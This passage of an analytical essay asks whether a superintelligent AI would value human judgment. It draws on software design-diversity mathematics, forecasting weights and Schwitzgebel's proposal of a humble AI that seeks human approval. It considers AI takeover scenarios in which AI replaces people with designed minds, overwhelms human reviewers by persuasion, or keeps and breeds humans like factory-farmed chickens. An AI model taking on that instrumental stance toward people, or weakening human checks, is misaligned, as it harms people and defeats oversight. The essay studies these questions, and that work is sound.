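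*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) suggests that subjective human knowledge may have a value that neither people nor AI can measure. If so, the AI could not determine whether consulting people is worth the resources it takes.

### Designing minds to disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant for the sake of argument that even a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives. But they say it could get these better by designing a wide range of AI minds, which would be far more diverse than people and take fewer resources to run.

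They also cite chess and medical diagnosis, where AI alone often does better than a person and an AI together. The medical example is weaker, because adding a doctor improved the pooled diagnoses in a study by Zöller and colleagues. But the models in that study are now old, and the reply concerns an AI far more capable than any of them.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that Hong and Page's reasoning about diverse problem solvers applies equally to AI models, so the value of diversity does not seem to depend on anything special about people. They describe three ways to diversify a team of AI agents: sample their answers more randomly, give them different roles, or build them from different data and architectures.

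Singer and Garzino Demo expect the most from different data and architectures. More random sampling does little for errors a model is confident about, and the effect of different roles depends on whether the model already has the missing knowledge. They also doubt that current "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to specialised parts of one network, provide real diversity, because those parts learn together and share blind spots.

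### Inherited blind spots

The best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a designer may pass its own blind spots to the minds it designs. Even if it varies them in every way it thinks of, it cannot deliberately vary an assumption it does not know it is making, or measure how much the new minds differ in ways it does not know about.

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. To protect trains and aircraft from software faults, they sometimes had separate teams write different programs for the same job. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that these programs still tend to fail together, even if the teams never communicate, because most teams find the same cases hard.

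Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular case. If two teams work separately but in similar ways, the chance that both programs fail on a random case is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so otherwise the programs fail together more often than independent ones would. If the teams use different methods, A and B, the formula becomes

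average of θ_Aθ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative if cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller proved in 1989 that versions developed in deliberately different ways can therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent (recounted in Feldt, 1998, *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*). This favours Yudkowsky and Soares's position, since a superintelligence could choose designs with opposite weaknesses, whereas people's weaknesses come from evolution and upbringing.

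The table shows how a blind spot affects that advantage. In this invented example, each program has a 30% chance of failing on its hardest tenth of cases and a 1% chance on the rest. The last row adds a blind spot of 1% of cases, on which every program fails because no designer knows that such cases exist.

| Arrangement | Cases on which both programs fail |
|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 0.15% |
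| Similar methods, same hard cases | 0.91% |
| Different methods, different hard cases | 0.07% |
| Different methods with a shared blind spot | 1.07% |

If the designers tested only the kinds of cases they knew about, they would measure about 0.07% for each of the last two arrangements. Adding a hundred more programs with the same blind spot would not bring the true figure below 1%.

Littlewood and colleagues found no practical way to judge how closely failures are related without testing the whole system extensively. Their longer review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), mentions that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the system met that target.

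The researchers also derived a simple upper limit on how often two programs fail together. If a program fails on one case in 1,000, and no single fault has more than a 10% chance of being in any program, then a pair of programs should fail together on at most about one case in 10,000. But the derivation assumes that a fault in one program doesn't make the same fault more likely in the other. When one designer's mistake goes into both programs, that assumption is false and the limit no longer holds.

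One weakness of this answer is that if an AI cannot measure how the minds it designs differ from it in unknown ways, it cannot measure how people differ from it in those ways either. People might even share its oldest blind spots, since it may have learned them from human writing. The case for people is that they existed before the AI, so an error that arose later in its development has no obvious way to reach them, unless they pick it up by using AI.

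### Random variation and separate evolution

A designer could try to escape its assumptions by varying its designs at random. If one random design in 10,000 lacked a particular blind spot, about 30,000 designs would give a 95% chance of including at least one without it. A superintelligence might easily generate that many.

An AI designer that creates randomly varied minds as a substitute for human judgment would have to recognise the ones that don't share its mistakes. Suppose it grades them on 1,000 questions using its own answers, ten of which are wrong. A mind that shares all ten mistakes can score 1,000, while a mind that shares none can score at most 990. If the designer kept the highest scorers, it would discard the minds it was looking for. If real-world outcomes determined the right answers instead, the scores would reverse and the selection would work. Random variation is therefore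 a good substitute for human judgment when outcomes show which answers are right, but a poor one when the designer has to grade the answers itself.

Random variation also covers only what the designer chooses to randomise. Thousands of models with different random starting points could still learn the same misconception from the same data.

Separate evolution goes further, because the designer would not select the minds at all. They would develop in their own environment, like the isolated AIs that Edge proposes. A real environment, such as the deep sea, would avoid the mistakes about how the world works that a designer could build into a simulated one.

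Such minds might be hard to consult. The Edge essay cites Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him, because lions live so differently that their concepts would differ from ours. An AI that had evolved on the sea floor might notice an error in its designer's reasoning and have no way to explain it. People would be easier to consult, because AI trained on human writing can already understand them.

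People also exist already, so an AI would only need to sustain them, whereas separately evolved minds might take a long time to develop. This makes the claim that no alternative takes fewer resources more plausible for the first superintelligences than for ones with centuries to prepare. None of the arguments above shows that separate evolution would fail in the long run.

### The growing gap in ability

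Even if people remained the only source of errors that differ from the AI's, their answers would become less valuable as AI improved. By the weight formula from forecasting, a person whose typical error is *s* times the AI's should get a positive weight only if the person's errors and the AI's correlate at less than 1/*s*. The table shows what this means for larger values of *s*. The last column gives the number of past questions with known answers, about 4*s*², that the AI would need to tell uncorrelated errors from errors correlated at 1/*s*.

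| Person's typical error, compared with the AI's | Correlation must be below | Cut in squared error if errors are unrelated | Past questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 0.5 | 20% | 16 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 1% | 400 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.01% | 40,000 |

Several of the studies that compared people with recent models found correlations of around 0.3 between their errors. If that figure held for more capable AI, human judgments would no longer deserve any positive weight once their errors were more than about three times as large as the AI's. But the correlation could fall if the AI's remaining mistakes had nothing to do with what people find hard, or rise if only the hardest questions were left and people failed on those too.

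People could still find errors that others then confirm, but the search would take a lot of work. Suppose an AI is wrong on one yes-or-no question in 1,000, a person is wrong on one in five, and their errors are unrelated. Over 100,000 questions, the person would catch 80 of the AI's 100 errors and raise 19,980 mistaken objections, so only about one objection in 250 would be correct. Checking them all could be worthwhile if each error endangered a city and each check took a second, but it would not be for most work.

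### Questions on which people are the standard

The gap in ability between humans and advanced AI matters much less when the question is what people want. If residents say they would rather have a park than a car park, an AI that predicted the opposite was wrong, however capable it is. The residents' answer largely determines what the right answer is, so it is more than a check on the AI's prediction.

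People can still misjudge what they will enjoy, or want something because of a factual mistake. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a related difficulty. He imagines people who are aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one scenario, these people never develop a theory of infectious disease and are helpless when a serious disease strikes. The ants could not have asked for medicine, but they would presumably have wanted to survive. Similarly, people could remain the authority on the ends they care about while AI knew far more about how to achieve them.

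An AI might also predict people's wishes without asking them. Current models are not very good at this, as Li, Yu and Li's panel of AI judges showed. Better models could do better, but someone would still have to ask people now and then to check whether the predictions had drifted.

That need not involve many people. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of a population that favours a policy to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or eight billion.

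What people want also matters only to an AI that has some reason to care about it. A company's AI needs to know what customers will buy, and a manipulative AI needs to know what will persuade people. An AI with no use for people would not need to answer such questions, so it could not get them wrong.

Two other arguments depend on a similar assumption. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Weyl argues that digital systems separated from people become dangerous because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. That is a good reason for developers to keep people involved, but an AI that ran its own factories could get feedback from instruments. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would keep many competing values because they limit one another's extremes. It also observes that language models already reflect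 many human perspectives, so an AI might keep that variety without keeping people.

### A humble superintelligence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *Humble Superintelligence* that developers might be able to design a superintelligence that is humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone, and that they should try. He does not argue that every superintelligence would find people useful.

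Schwitzgebel compares a superintelligence to a professor teaching Kant. The professor knows far more than the students and could easily out-argue them, but can still accept that a student may be right about some passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an expert who disagrees, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence with a contrary view.

A cautious AI would limit what it does even when it is confident. If one agent can carry out an action alone, one agent in a hundred who wrongly thinks it beneficial can impose it on everyone. Schwitzgebel proposes that the AI seek approval before acting, without manipulating anyone to get it, then take small steps and watch what happens.

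A rule like this can make a person useful even if they are much less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and its copies approve them all. A person reviews each action and rejects 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the good ones. The person is right about 80% of the actions, while the copies are right about 99%. But the person's veto blocks eight harmful actions along with 198 good ones, so it is worth having if a harmful action does more than about 25 times as much damage as blocking a good one. A catastrophe would easily do that much damage. If the AI can revise a blocked action and propose it again, blocking a good one does even less damage.

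Human judgment works as a check because it is independent of the AI's, and an AI that out-argues its reviewers could unintentionally destroy that independence. If AI persuades mainly by supplying large amounts of information, as experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, even honest arguments from a superintelligence might overwhelm people.

Schwitzgebel's proposal also does not make people indispensable. The AI would seek approval both from people and from other superintelligences with different designs or goals, and the other superintelligences might be better reviewers on technical questions. The professor may also learn more from the imagined expert than from the student.

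The attitude behind the caution also matters. Schwitzgebel suggests that a superintelligence might value people as a nature lover values wild animals, leaving them to live in their own way. A commenter objected that this stance could permit it to manage or experiment on people almost without limit. A park ranger who loves wolves, for example, still decides how many there should be without any input from them.

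### From being useful to being treated well

People in this debate often conflate three conclusions, none of which implies the next: that human judgment has some value to an advanced AI, that it is worth what it takes to obtain, and that the AI would keep many people and treat them well.

A person who is far less accurate than an AI can still slightly improve its estimates if their errors are unrelated to the AI's. But using human judgment is worthwhile only if the AI could not get a larger improvement by spending the same resources on another experiment or a newly designed mind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it could, though they give no figures for the resources that either people or designed minds would require.

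Even if consulting people is worthwhile, an AI might need very few of them. When people make similar errors, one adviser provides most of the benefit of consulting many. Varied ideas and specialised knowledge are better reasons to keep more people, but even a million advisers would be about 0.01% of the people alive today.

People whom an AI kept as advisers might not live well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to chickens. Keeping hens is still the most efficient way for people to get eggs, and the result is factory farming. Farmers have also bred chickens to be more productive, and some now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. An AI that valued people only for their judgment could likewise house them with as few resources as possible and breed them to give better answers.

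*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* offers the most direct objection to this comparison. It argues that coercion can destroy the conditions in which independent minds produce knowledge. An opinion, unlike an egg, may depend on how its producer is treated. Frightened advisers may say what they think the AI wants to hear, and people bred to one design would lose the variety that made them worth consulting.

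This would give a self-interested AI a reason to allow its advisers the freedoms that affect their answers. But it would have no reason to prevent suffering that left their judgment intact, or to spare anyone it did not consult.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would live well only if the AI cared about them at least a little for their own sake. Aaronson tentatively suggests trying to instil such concern directly. Developers would teach AI to protect minds that cannot be copied or restored, and to defer to their wishes where possible, because each gets only one chance at life. An AI that accepted this would have a reason to protect people even if their judgment was of no use to it.
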